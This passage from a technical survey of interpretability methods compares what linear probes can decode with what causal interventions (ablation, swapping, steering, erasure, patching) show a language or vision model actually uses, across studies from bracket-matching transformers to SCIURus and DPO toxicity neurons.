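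Large spaces also make it unlikely that two directions will line up by accident. The dot product of two random directions of length one is typically about 1/√d, where d is the number of coordinates. For Gemma that is 1/48, or about 0.02, which corresponds to an angle of nearly 89 degrees. For two random sets of k directions, Fadnavis and colleagues calculate a typical angle of

arccos √(k/d)

With k = 2, this comes to 88.3 degrees. The measured angle between the probe's pair of directions and the most damaging pair was also 88.3 degrees, so the probe's directions were no closer to the damaging ones than expected by chance.

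A direction with an angle near 90 degrees may still affect the output by some other route, as Fadnavis and colleagues point out. They also calculated four directions from the model's gradients, which were 85.3 degrees from the four most damaging directions, only slightly closer than the 87.6 degrees expected by chance. Yet deleting them lowered accuracy by 6 points, compared with 0.04 for random sets. Ablation is therefore a better guide than the angle to whether the model uses a direction.

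Fadnavis and colleagues repeated the comparison on two more tasks, with 25 random controls for each. Their clearest result was on single-digit addition, where the probe was perfectly accurate. Deleting the probe's directions did not reduce the model's accuracy, whereas deleting the most damaging directions reduced it by 68 points.

In the other task, which involved movement along a number line, deleting the probe's directions raised accuracy by 6 points, while deleting random ones lowered it by about 1. This gain is also an effect on the model's output, and it suggests that the probe's directions were interfering with the answers. Fadnavis and colleagues instead count it as further evidence that these directions are not used.

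### Information left over after use

Information can remain in a vision transformer after the model stops using it. The model cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. An extra token, called CLS, gathers information from the whole image for the final classification. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count between one and ten black shapes on a grid, which it learned to do perfectly.

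They trained linear probes to read the number of shapes in an image from single tokens. They also copied tokens between runs on images with different numbers of shapes and checked whether the model's answer changed.

| Token | Layers | Can a probe read the count? | Does copying the token change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch with a shape | Middle | Weakly | Yes |
| Patch with a shape | Final | Yes, above 90 percent | No |
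| CLS | Middle | Yes, about 90 percent | No |
| CLS | Final | Yes | Yes |

Huang and Chang suggest, as a preliminary explanation, that by the final layers attention has stopped carrying the count from the patches to CLS. The patches still contain the count, but it can no longer affect the answer.

This is stronger evidence than deleting a single direction, because copying replaces everything in the token. Copying a single token might still miss information that the model holds in several tokens at once. Huang and Chang partly addressed this by copying two patches together, from an image with four shapes into a run on an image with one. The answer rose to three in layers 6 and 7, but stayed at one in layers 9 to 11.

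The middle layers are harder to explain. Huang and Chang copied a patch containing a shape that was present in both images, so the copying added no new shape. The answer still changed from one to two, so the patch must have contained some information about the rest of the image. That information was probably imprecise, because with larger numbers the copying often moved the answer toward the correct count without reaching it. A linear probe could easily miss such a signal.

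It would be hasty to class the CLS token in the middle layers as unused, because later layers continue to write to it from the patches and may correct whatever the researchers copied in.

Huang and Chang checked the pattern on 20 pairs of images and used background patches as a baseline for the probes. By the final layers, a probe could also decode the count from the background patches. They don't report copying patches that were empty in both images, which would have shown whether the middle-layer effect was specific to patches with shapes.

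Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, chose a task for which we know exactly what information is needed. They trained two-layer transformers, with one attention head per layer, on strings of balanced brackets such as "([{}])". A closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open, known as the top of the stack. Two quantities describe the nesting. Depth is the number of brackets currently open, and distance is the number of steps between two brackets in the tree that represents the nesting.

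On four harder versions of the task, accuracy on closing brackets at least ten positions after their partners was above 99.8 percent. Depth could be decoded in all four, with R² between 0.71 and 0.89, but deleting the depth direction did not affect accuracy. Blocking attention from the closing bracket to the top of the stack in the second layer lowered accuracy by 96.7 points, while blocking a random attention link lowered it by 1.4.

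The evidence about distance is more complicated. In the basic version of the task, the probe's predictions had a correlation of only 0.35 with the true distances, and R² was −0.17, worse than always guessing the average. Distance is therefore a doubtful example of something decodable. The effects of deleting its directions are still informative:

| Directions deleted, out of 64 | Points lost, distance directions | Points lost, random directions |
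|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 | 19.7 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 30.1 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 48.5 |
| 16 | 31.6 | 62.5 |
| 32 | 45.8 | 75.1 |

Deleting a few random directions out of 2,304 did almost nothing in Gemma, but deleting a few in this much smaller model was very harmful. Deleting the distance directions did far less damage than deleting random ones, so the output was unusually insensitive to the distance directions.

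Sharma and colleagues read depth and distance from the final block, after both attention steps, so deleting a direction there can't show whether attention used the same information earlier.

Sharma and colleagues therefore ran another test on the queries and keys, the vectors that an attention head compares to determine where it attends. Before the test, the share of attention going to the top of the stack was close to 1. When they removed the parts of the queries and keys that corresponded to the probe's directions, that share fell by 0.78 with 8 dimensions removed and by 0.89 with 32. They conclude that the attention mechanism probably uses this information. If so, the directions at the final block are left over from a step that needed them. But they report no random control for this test, and since random deletions did so much damage elsewhere in the model, some of this effect may be general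 damage too.

The model could largely do without a readable direction even for the top of the stack. A probe identified the correct bracket type from the residual stream with 100 percent accuracy, but deleting the probe's directions there did much less harm than blocking the attention link. Calling a direction "unused" therefore applies only to a particular place in the network and doesn't imply that the model has no use for the concept.

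Sharma and colleagues extended the study to simple English sentences in which a verb had to agree with its subject. Blocking attention from the verb to the subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs. In the fourth, they had to block it in both layers to get the same result. The experiment supports their account of attention, but it adds little to the evidence about unused directions because they don't report deleting any of the decoded directions in this task.

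### What an attribution of an unused direction is worth

An attribution can be accurate even if the model doesn't use the direction it explains. For the depth probe, it might correctly identify the components that track how many brackets are open. This would help someone studying how the model forms this signal, but it would not explain how the model chooses the right closing bracket, since deleting the depth direction leaves that choice unchanged.

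The depth attribution would also not be a good guide to which components to edit. A head near the top of the ranking could still be essential because it also carries the type of the open bracket, but it would have been ranked there for its contribution to the depth direction.

A null result also applies only to what the researchers deleted and what they measured. Without a refit check, the concept may survive in other directions. The model may also use the deleted direction for a behaviour that the researchers didn't measure. In the bracket task, the training strings had a maximum depth, beyond which no new bracket could open, and a string could end only when no brackets were open. Predicting when a bracket can't open or when a string can end requires some information about depth. Sharma and colleagues measured whether the model chose the right type of closing bracket, which doesn't require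 that information. The components in a depth attribution might therefore help explain when the model expects a string to end.

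## How to test whether a model uses a direction

The simplest test of whether a model uses a direction w is to delete w from the activation and see whether the model's answers get worse. Researchers also erase whole sets of directions, swap the activation's coordinate along w between two runs, and steer the model by adding multiples of w to the activation.

Deleting, swapping and steering along a single direction all move the activation along w and leave the rest of it alone. If the activation moves a small distance s along w, the output changes by about s(g · w), where g is the gradient of the output. On a given input, the tests therefore differ only in how far they move it:

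| Test | Distance moved along w | First-order change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Projecting out w | −(w · h) | −(w · h)(g · w) |
| Swapping in the coordinate from another run, h′ | w · (h′ − h) | w · (h′ − h) × (g · w) |
| Steering with strength ε | ε | ε(g · w) |

If g · w is zero, none of the tests has a first-order effect. If it isn't, steering has an effect because the researcher chooses ε. But projection has little effect when the activation has only a small component along w, and swapping has little effect when the two runs have similar components along w. Steering can therefore change the output even when the model's own activations hardly vary along w.

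### Projecting out one direction

In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang argues that the drop in accuracy after projecting out one direction doesn't show whether the model needs the concept, because the concept usually remains in the activation. Researchers often take a large drop as evidence that the model needs the concept and a drop near zero as evidence that it doesn't.

Suppose a model writes a label y, either 1 or −1, into both coordinates of an activation, so that h = (y, y), and a probe reads the first coordinate. Projecting out the probe's direction leaves (0, y), so the probe reads zero. The refit check consists of training a new probe on these altered activations. In this example, the new probe can still read y perfectly from the second coordinate.

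The effect on the model depends on which coordinate the later layers read. Accuracy collapses if they read the first, even though y is still present, but stays the same if they read the second, even though the model may depend on y completely.

A large drop is still good evidence that the model's later layers use w, provided that deleting random directions does much less damage. It doesn't show that the model needs the concept, because the concept is still available after the deletion and the damage may come from losing other information along w. A drop near zero shows only that the output doesn't depend on w for the inputs tested.

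Jiang ran the refit check on small four-layer networks of five kinds: transformers, two versions of Mamba (an architecture that updates a running state instead of using attention), and two older recurrent networks, LSTM and GRU. Each network learned one of three tasks. In Parity, it reports at every position whether it has seen an odd number of 1s. In the second task, it reports the combined result of the reorderings of three objects so far, and in the third, it reports the current depth in a string of brackets. There were four training runs for each combination of network and task, 60 in total.

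After Jiang deleted one direction, the refitted probe came within 0.02 of its original score in 58 of the 60 runs. Both exceptions were Mamba networks on Parity, and only one had a large drop in score. Refitted probes also recovered when Jiang deleted every direction that the original probe used.

On bracket depth, deleting one direction reduced task accuracy by close to a third, while the refitted probe did as well as before. On the other two tasks, the deletion reduced accuracy by at most 4.9 percent. An appendix reports losses on Parity of 19 percent for Mamba and 32 percent for the transformer, which are hard to reconcile with the 4.9 percent figure. The refitted probe's result doesn't depend on which figures are right.

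*The Truth Was Never Gone* describes the same problem with a truth direction. After deletions at layer 24, newly trained probes still scored between 0.91 and 1.00, so the paper calls the ablation result "uninterpretable rather than negative".

A null result can also come from a poorly chosen direction. Researchers often rescale the coordinates of the activations to have equal spread before fitting a probe. Converting the probe back to the original units divides each weight by that coordinate's spread, which can leave w pointing along coordinates that barely vary. Jiang found this in Mamba-130M, a pretrained model fine-tuned on Parity. Its activations varied no more along w than along a random direction, so deleting w should have little effect, and it reduced performance by only 0.02 percent.

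The effect of deleting a direction also depends on the layer. In Mamba-130M fine-tuned on bracket depth, the probe was most accurate at the last layer, layer 23. Deleting its direction there lowered performance by 0.7 percent, while deleting the direction found at layer 19 lowered it by 46 percent. A researcher who tested only the layer with the best probe would have missed the effect at layer 19.

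### Erasing a whole subspace

To remove a concept more thoroughly, Jiang used iterative nullspace projection, the procedure behind amnesic probing. This procedure collects directions until no linear probe does better than chance. Jiang then deleted these directions while the model ran and compared the damage with that from deleting a random subspace of the same dimension.

The losses below are relative, and a loss of 1 means that accuracy fell to chance. Pythia-160M is a pretrained transformer that Jiang also fine-tuned on these tasks.

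| Model and task | Average directions deleted | Fresh probe afterwards (chance) | Loss, probe's subspace | Loss, random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, Parity | 96 of 128 | 0.66 (0.50) | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Small LSTM, Parity | 100 of 128 | 0.86 (0.50) | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Small transformer, bracket depth | 100 of 128 | 0.31 (0.09) | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Pythia-160M, Parity | 140 of 768 | 0.54 (0.50) | 0.71 | 0.02 |
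| Mamba-130M, Parity | 255 of 768 | 0.64 (0.50) | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Pythia-160M, bracket depth | 256 of 768 | 0.42 (0.09) | 0.92 | 0.42 |

We need the matched random controls to interpret these numbers. On Parity, deleting random directions did almost nothing, so the damage was specific to the directions the probes found. On bracket depth, deleting 100 random directions out of 128 was already very harmful. Jiang therefore also compared the small transformers after deleting 32 directions. The loss was 0.83 for the probe's subspace and 0.04 for a random one.

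Jiang concludes that the models depend on these readable representations, even where deleting one direction had suggested otherwise. The evidence is strong that the models use the erased directions, but weaker that they need the concept, because many of the erasures were incomplete. In the LSTM on Parity, the model lost nearly all of its accuracy after the erasure, but a fresh probe was still 86 percent accurate. By the refit check, the concept was still available, so the loss can't show what happens without it. Among the pretrained models, the probe fell to chance in only 4 of 16 runs before Jiang's limit of 256 directions.

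The choice of tasks also made a large loss likely. Jiang had trained every model to output the same label that the probe read. On Parity, the erasure was usually in the last layer or close to it, where little remains except normalisation and the step that produces the answer. A model would be unlikely to give an answer after losing all the directions that encode it. The result is therefore weak evidence about concepts that a model represents while doing something else, such as truth during ordinary conversation.

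The random subspaces matched the erased ones in dimension, but not necessarily in how much of the activation they removed. Jiang did match the amount removed for single directions. Removing random directions with about the same variance as the probe's direction caused a drop of at most 0.4 percent.

Linear erasure can miss information that a network still uses. After Jiang deleted 23 directions from the last layer of a small Mamba network, a newly trained linear probe scored 51.4 percent on Parity, close to guessing, but the network still solved the task. Since the network computed its answers from the edited activations, either those activations still held the answer in a form that the linear probes missed, or the intervention failed.

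Jiang acknowledges that the method removes only what a linear probe can read. Before erasure, small nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones at the key layers, but this doesn't show that they would also fail after erasure. Jiang also cites Ravfogel and colleagues (2022), who found that after they erased a concept so that one nonlinear classifier couldn't detect it, another still could.

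### Would the null results on brackets survive?

Sharma and colleagues don't report a refit check for their null result on bracket depth, and the result would probably fail one. Depth is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones, so, as Jiang points out, a probe can easily read it from any representation that contains both counts. The null result still shows that the output didn't depend on the depth direction at the final block, but it doesn't show that the model chose its brackets without using depth.

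Jiang's results on depth don't show that it used depth, because those models had learned to report depth. The training task can greatly change what a model represents. In a further experiment, Jiang trained transformers on the same bracket strings either to name the innermost open bracket or to report the depth. At layer 2, a probe identified that bracket with 96 percent accuracy in the models trained to name it, but only 54 percent in those trained to report depth, where guessing would give 50.

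The null results for distance have the same weakness. The distance probe used 32 dimensions, so deleting two, four or eight directions left at least 24 intact. A new probe would probably do about as well as the original, which wasn't very accurate. Deleting 32 directions did lower accuracy sharply.

The attention result doesn't need a refit check, because blocking attention to the matching bracket stops information from passing through that link, whichever directions carry it.

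Amnesic probing's null result on phrase boundaries is more secure than the depth result, because refitting is part of the procedure.

### Swapping one coordinate between runs

A coordinate swap replaces h with h + (w · h′ − w · h)w. This gives the coordinate along w its value from the other run and leaves everything at right angles to w unchanged. The swap therefore measures the effect through the direction using a value that the model produced. Projection instead sets the coordinate to zero, which the model may rarely produce.

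In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) used coordinate swaps to study how Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B answer multiple-choice questions. In one set of prompts, the model reads that an object is white, sees four colours labelled A to D, and has to give the letter for "white". Wong and colleagues trained a probe on school science questions to tell, from the activation at the end of each option, whether that option was correct. On the colour prompts, the probe still identified the correct colour perfectly in the middle and late layers.

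They then created pairs of prompts by swapping either the letters or the contents of two options. They copied the probe's coordinate from one run into the other and measured how far the logit of the first run's answer recovered. A score of 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery.

| Options matched by | Llama, letters moved | Llama, contents moved | Qwen, letters moved | Qwen, contents moved |
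|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter, one coordinate | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Letter, whole activation | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Content, one coordinate | −0.01 | −0.28 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Content, whole activation | 1.02 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

When Wong and colleagues matched options by letter, changing a single coordinate recovered a large part of the original answer. This is fairly strong evidence that the models use the direction, although the researchers don't compare it with random directions.

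They interpret the low scores for matching by content as a sign that the feature is linked to the letter. But a probe for correctness should give similar readings for "white" in both runs, because "white" is the correct answer in both. The swap would then change very little, even if the model relied heavily on the direction. Matching by letter pairs a correct option with an incorrect one, so the swap changes the reading much more. The low scores may therefore reflect a small change in the reading, and reports of a null result from a swap should include the size of that change.

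Wong and colleagues also trained a four-class probe to identify the winning option after the model had processed all of them. At the end of the last option, the probe was highly accurate in the middle layers, but swapping the probe's whole subspace had a negligible effect on the answer. The effect became large only at the opening parenthesis just before the answer letter. They conclude that the model selects the winning option early and converts it into a letter later.

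The early null result applies only to one token position. The activations at the ends of the individual options were intact, and the successful swaps showed that activations there affect the answer, so information about the answer could have reached later tokens from those positions. Wong and colleagues also caution against comparing the two experiments directly, since one swaps a single dimension and the other swaps several.

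### Dormant pathways

When the contents were moved and options were matched by letter, swapping one coordinate in Llama recovered 0.75 of the answer, but copying the whole activation recovered only 0.18. Wong and colleagues suggest that the whole activation carried details from another option that didn't fit the new context.

*Whose Effect Is It?* proves that the effects of parts at right angles add up, to first order, to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole if the other parts counteract it. The extra effect may therefore come from a combination of activations that the model would not normally produce.

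Suppose the activations in two runs differ by Δh = (1, 0) and the output's gradient with respect to the activation is g = (0, 1). The input changes only the first coordinate, but the output depends only on the second. Because the second coordinate is the same in both runs, its pathway to the output is dormant, and copying the whole activation from one run to the other doesn't change the output.

If we now swap only the coordinate along the diagonal d = (0.71, 0.71), the output changes by 0.5, because the runs differ by 0.71 along d and g · d is also 0.71. The swap adds 0.5 to the second coordinate, which was the same in both runs. Swapping along the other diagonal changes the output by −0.5, so the two effects cancel. A researcher who tested only d would wrongly conclude that the model uses it to pass on the difference between the inputs.

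In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) reported this kind of illusion in a language model. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. They patched a direction in the hidden activation of the eighth MLP layer and concluded that this activated a dormant pathway. For comparison, they separately patched the part of the direction that can affect the layer's output and the part that can't. They also patched the full MLP activation and the full residual stream. The illusion was slightly stronger when they patched 100-dimensional subspaces, so using more dimensions doesn't solve the problem.

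Wu and colleagues dispute this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that even intuitive, desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition, and they attribute the observed cases to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

*Whose Effect Is It?* supports the part of the reply about training. It examines distributed alignment search, which learns a direction by rewarding swaps that push the output towards the other run's answer. On a film-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, swapping one learned direction just before the output moved the output three times as far as replacing the entire input. Training the direction to match the effect of the full replacement, instead of rewarding ever larger effects, removed most of the excess across fourteen models.

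But false positives remain a concern because, within the network, the learned directions also had effects at places where copying the whole activation had no significant effect. Most of this extra effect came from changes in where later attention heads attended. The paper also cites work by Grant and colleagues (2026) showing that interventions can push activations outside their normal range and activate hidden pathways.

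A probe direction is less prone to this problem because its training doesn't reward effects on the output. If the activations in every pair of runs differ along the same line, the difference of averages points along that line, and swapping along it has the same first-order effect as copying the whole activation. In the example above, this direction is (1, 0), and swapping along it has zero effect, which is correct. A logistic-regression probe can tilt away from this direction and accidentally include part of a dormant pathway. Copying the whole activation at the same place is therefore a useful check on any swap.

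### A placebo direction in chess

Random directions may be too easy a control, because most of them don't represent anything in the model. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* tests a stricter control in a 270-million-parameter chess transformer that plays without searching through future moves. The concept is the absolute pin, in which a piece can't move without exposing its own king to check.

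A linear probe detected pins much better than several baselines, including an untrained model and random labels. Patching along the pin direction also changed the model's prediction of how good a position was. The study then tested a direction for a broader concept, whether the king is in line with an enemy queen, rook or bishop. This alignment occurs in every absolute pin, but also in positions without a pin.

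At the same magnitude, this placebo direction had a larger effect than the pin direction. The two directions were almost at right angles, so overlap between them is unlikely to explain much of the pin direction's effect. The pin direction may still affect the model's evaluation, but the size of its effect is poor evidence that the model uses pins in particular.

The effect of patching also depended on which output was measured. Patching moved the model's evaluations into a different numbered range much more often than it changed the recommended move. The layer where the probe worked best was again different from the layer where patching had the most effect.

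### Adding the direction

Steering shows that moving activations far enough along a direction can change the output, but not that the model's own activations move that far. The result therefore needs a comparison with removal or swapping.

In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) made this comparison in Gemma-2-9B-it. They told the model to choose 1, 2 or 3 and score as many points as it could, with each number worth that many points. Some prompts added that choosing 3 would cause pain, and others that choosing 2 would bring pleasure. The model always chose 3 when the prompt mentioned neither, but almost never when told that 3 would cause pain.

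Bianco and Shiller's linear probe perfectly separated pain prompts from pleasure prompts, starting in the earliest layers. But they tested it on the prompts they had trained it on, and a word-count classifier also did fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.74.

The direction was calculated from the difference between the average activations for pleasure and pain. Before any intervention, the logit of "2" minus the logit of "3" was 1.25.

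| Intervention at layer 15, final token | Change in margin |
|---|---|
| Steer towards pleasure, strength 200 | +0.94 |
| Steer towards pain, strength 200 | −1.56 |
| Steer in either direction, strength up to 2 | About 0 |
| Project out the direction | −0.125 |
| Replace the whole activation with a class average | 0 |
| Steer along the output direction for "2" minus "3", strength 200 | +49.8 |

Steering had a clear effect, but removal had very little. Bianco and Shiller suggest that the information is spread over several parts of the model, so removing it from one place leaves copies elsewhere.

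The difference could also arise because the activation's component along the direction was much smaller than the steering strength, so projection moved the activation less than steering did. If the steering effect were proportional to its strength, a change of 0.125 would correspond to moving about 16 to 27 units, far less than 200. Bianco and Shiller recommend that future studies set the steering strength according to how much activations naturally vary.

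Rounding could account for some of the 0.125 change, because all the reported margins are multiples of 1/32, which suggests low-precision arithmetic. The paper also warns that some of these tests used few prompts and had no uncertainty intervals.

Replacing the whole activation had no effect, which makes it doubtful that the model was using the information at that location. Layer 15 is early in a 42-layer network, and later attention heads could still read the words "pain" and "pleasure" from earlier tokens. Steering with the corresponding direction at layer 13 also lowered the margin when it should have raised it. The study is therefore only a tentative example of a direction that can steer the model without being needed.

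### The minimum evidence for "used" and "not used"

To show that a model uses a direction, a researcher needs a swap or projection that changes the output more than matched random controls do. Steering at strengths beyond the natural range is not enough. For a swap, copying the whole activation at the same place should move the output the same way. If it doesn't, the researcher has to rule out a dormant pathway.

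Showing that the model uses the concept requires more specific evidence. The output should change in the way expected from the concept, as when marking a different option as correct makes the model favour that option's letter. Directions for related concepts should not produce this change equally well.

To show that a model doesn't use a direction, a researcher needs a swap that changes the probe readout by a realistic amount but leaves the output within a stated margin of its original value. The researcher also needs a positive control, such as copying the whole activation, to show that an intervention at that place can affect the output. To show that the model doesn't need the concept at that layer, the researcher has to erase the concept until refitted probes, preferably including nonlinear ones, fall to chance, and then find that the model still performs as before. Even then, the model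 may use the concept at other layers or token positions, and later components may compensate for the loss.

One set of inputs on which the output changes is enough to show that a model uses a direction. A negative result applies only to the tested inputs, because g · w can be zero on those and large on others.

The result also depends on which output the researcher measures. The pin direction clearly affects the chess model's evaluations, but a researcher who looked only at the model's recommended moves might conclude that the direction hardly mattered.

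## Studies where both measures pick out similar components

A fair comparison of the two measures requires recording both the probe's output and the model's answer for every intervention. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this for eight Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models with two to thirteen billion parameters. They concluded that the parts of a model that produce an answer are largely the same as the parts that produce the signal of how likely that answer is to be right.

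For each question, they sampled 32 answers from the model and recorded the share that were correct. They trained a logistic probe to predict this share from the last layer's activation at the final token of the prompt. The probe's output, p, is the readout R converted to a number between 0 and 1. If the model gets a question right in 47 percent of samples, p should be 0.47. The output measure, m, is the model's probability of giving the right answer.

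The questions came from five datasets, most of which test factual recall: TriviaQA, WebQuestions, MMLU, ARC and CounterFact. On held-out questions from the first four, the probes' balanced accuracy ranged from 50 to 78 percent. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to questions the model gets right and questions it gets wrong, so guessing would score 50 percent.

### Restoring one location at a time

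The first experiment used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. Teplica and colleagues ran the model on each question (the clean run), then again with the embeddings of the question's subject, such as a person's name, set to zero (the corrupted run). They repeated the corrupted run many times, each time restoring the clean activation at one layer and token. In this experiment, m is the probability of the correct answer's first token.

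If the same locations matter to the probe and the answer, a restoration that brings p halfway back to its clean value should do the same for m:

(predicted m − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted) = (p_restored − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

Suppose corruption lowers p from 0.8 to 0.2 and m from 0.9 to 0.1. A restoration that raises p to 0.35 recovers a quarter of the probe's drop, since 0.15/0.6 = 0.25. The formula then predicts that m will also recover a quarter of its drop and rise to 0.3.

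On a sample of 100 CounterFact questions, the formula's R² was above 0.6 in most cases. To see how well it would fit by chance, Teplica and colleagues shuffled the results among locations 1,000 times. The real fit was better than chance at the 5 percent level in 403 of 414 tests. The locations that mattered most formed two clusters, one in the earlier layers at the subject's tokens and one in the later layers at the last token.

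Some of this agreement was unavoidable. The model computes p and the first token of the answer from the same final activation, so restoring that activation returns both p and m to their clean values. Restoring a location that passes nothing on to the last token leaves both at their corrupted values. The formula fits perfectly in either case, so only the other locations provide evidence about whether the same components matter for both p and m.

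There were also exceptions. Interventions generally changed the probe's output more than the model's, and the size of the gap depended partly on the model. This gap doesn't change how the locations rank, as long as a larger effect on the probe always comes with a larger effect on the model's output.

The ranking failed when the correct answer appeared in the question. For "What is the owner of Google Street View?", restoring the token "Google" raised the probe's output but lowered the probability of the answer "Google" below its level in the corrupted run. This was common in such questions. Teplica and colleagues suggest that the model may have a mechanism that stops it from copying words from the question. A readout attribution would score this location as helping the model answer, but restoring it has the opposite effect.

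The experiment also excluded questions where the model gave the correct first token a probability of 5 percent or less in the clean run. Only 48 to 55 of the 100 questions remained for each model. This makes sense because one can't trace the source of a correct answer that the model never gives. But it removes cases like "What musical instrument does Terence Blanchard play?", where one model was confidently wrong and p may have followed the wrong answer. Measuring m for whichever answer the model preferred would have kept these questions.

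Teplica and colleagues also noticed that the attention heads that carry the answer to the last token are often in different layers from those that carry the signal about the answer. They describe the differences as small and think the probe draws directly on the mechanism that answers the question. But in these cases the two measures disagree about which individual heads matter.

### Removing whole layers

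In the second experiment, they set the output of one attention or MLP layer to zero at a time and averaged m and p over many questions. The prediction this time was that accuracy would fall by as much as the probe's output changed:

m_clean − predicted m = |p_ablated − p_clean|

Teplica and colleagues report a median R² of 0.33 over 38 combinations of model and dataset, though the 38 values in their appendix have a median of about 0.5. The fit was better than chance in 36 of the 38. In a smaller test on arithmetic problems, it was better than chance in 11 of 12.

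The formula can beat chance in the shuffling test and still predict accuracy poorly. In six of the 38 combinations, R² was negative, meaning the formula predicted accuracy worse than a constant guess would have, yet all six passed the test easily. A negative R² also doesn't prove that different layers matter for the probe and for accuracy. The formula assumes that p and m change by equal amounts, so it fails if removing each layer changes the probe three times as much as the accuracy, even though both measures then rank the layers identically.

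A few very destructive ablations can also produce a good fit. Suppose a model has 64 attention and MLP layers, and removing any of four of them lowers both m and p by 0.6. For the other 60, suppose the changes in m and p are unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 0.03. R² is then about 0.92, although the two measures are unrelated across 60 of the 64 layers. Teplica and colleagues acknowledge that zeroing an early or late MLP layer sometimes leaves a model unable to write coherent text. Such a layer is necessary for nearly everything the model does, so its effect on both measures is weak evidence of where the model handles uncertainty.

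The formula also treats a rise in the probe's output the same as a fall. Teplica and colleagues took the absolute value because severe damage can raise the probe's output but seldom makes the model more accurate. As a result, a layer counts as evidence of agreement even if removing it makes the model wrong and the probe more confident. Anyone using the probe to warn of wrong answers would regard that as a failure.

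The agreement may not require a good probe. On the part of ARC drawn from the "Mercury" test, the probe for Llama 2 13B had a balanced accuracy of only 50.1 percent, yet R² was 0.84, the second highest. The probe may still have ranked questions well, since any probe whose output always stays on the same side of the threshold scores 50 percent. But p and m are averaged over questions, so the fit doesn't show whether they change together on any particular question, and general damage to the model could also explain it.

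Large models often withstand the loss of a single layer, so in their third experiment Teplica and colleagues removed random sets of layers, giving each layer a 20 percent chance of removal. They then used linear regression to estimate how much removing each layer contributed to the change in m, and ran a second regression for p. This method is called COAR (component attribution via regression). They ran 2,000 trials for each of 32 combinations of model and dataset, and the two sets of estimates were more alike than chance would predict in all but one combination.

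The resemblance was modest, however. The estimates for p explained between 6 and 53 percent of the variation in the estimates for m, with a median of 20 percent. Noise may partly explain why the match wasn't closer. In all but one of the combinations, the regression for m explained no more than 22 percent of the variation in the model's success, and imprecise estimates would match poorly even if the true effects were the same. The experiment is therefore evidence that some of the same layers matter for both measures, but the two rankings could still differ considerably.

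Whole layers are also too coarse for many attributions. An attention layer in Llama 3 8B contains 32 heads. If the probe's reading comes from one head and the answer from another, removing the layer affects both, so the two measures appear to agree. Smaller units can reveal such differences. *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders and finds some features associated only with uncertainty, some only with incorrect answers, and some with both.

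### A probe trained on the model's own behaviour

SCIURus trained its probe on whether the model's own answers were right, so the probe is more likely to agree with the model's output than a truth probe, which is trained on whether statements are true.

The formula for a least-squares probe, w ∝ Σ⁻¹c, shows why. Suppose a researcher trains the probe to predict the output M itself, and M is a linear function of the activation, g · h plus a constant. Then c, which describes how each coordinate of h varies with the label, is equal to Σg. Substituting this gives

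w ∝ Σ⁻¹Σg = g

The probe direction is therefore the gradient direction, so the two effects must rank components in the same order. In the earlier example with three components and g = (0.2, 1), this probe would have w ≈ (0.196, 0.981), and the readout contributions of A, B and C would be 0.59, 2.16 and 1.96. This ranks them B, C, A, the same order as their effects on the output, whereas the original probe ranked them A, B, C.

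Real probes only approximate this, because M isn't linear and g varies between inputs. The approximation is especially loose for SCIURus, because the right answer is a different word for each question. Raising m therefore means raising a different logit each time, and no single direction can match all of those gradients. It is therefore a real finding that a single probe direction tracked m as well as it did. Still, the probe learned to detect whatever varied with the model's success across ordinary questions. Blanking out a subject's name turns a question the model can answer into one it can't, so it probably produces much the same variation.

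A useful control would be a second probe on the same activations, trained to predict something unrelated to the model's success, such as the topic of the question. If ablating layers disturbed this probe in the same pattern, the agreement in SCIURus would reflect general damage to the model. Teplica and colleagues don't report such a control, and their shuffling test only compares the real pattern with no pattern.

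They also don't move the activation along the probe direction alone, so they can't show how much of any layer's effect on the answer goes through that direction. Other work gives reason for caution. *Unsure but Certain* (2026) steered a diffusion language model, which generates text by repeatedly refining a draft, along a direction that predicts correctness. Steering changed the model's confidence in its answer but not its accuracy. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that probes can detect correctness even at places where steering and patching have no effect.

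### Neurons and toxic text

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025) compared the measures at a much finer scale, using single neurons, in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to make GPT-2 Medium, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B write less toxic text. DPO shows a model pairs of continuations and trains it to be more likely to produce the preferred one. They started from a claim by Lee and colleagues (2024) that DPO works mainly by lowering the activations of a few "toxic" neurons.

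Each MLP neuron i adds its activation aᵢ times a fixed vector vᵢ to the residual stream. Yang and colleagues trained a toxicity probe on the last layer and scored each neuron by how much DPO had reduced its contribution to the readout:

score = w · (aᵢvᵢ before DPO) − w · (aᵢvᵢ after DPO)

This is a direct readout attribution, so checking it against the readout would have been circular. Yang and colleagues instead checked it against the text the model generated. In the pre-DPO model, they set chosen neurons to their average post-DPO activations and had the model continue 1,199 prompts designed to provoke toxic replies. A separate classifier then rated the toxicity of the continuations.

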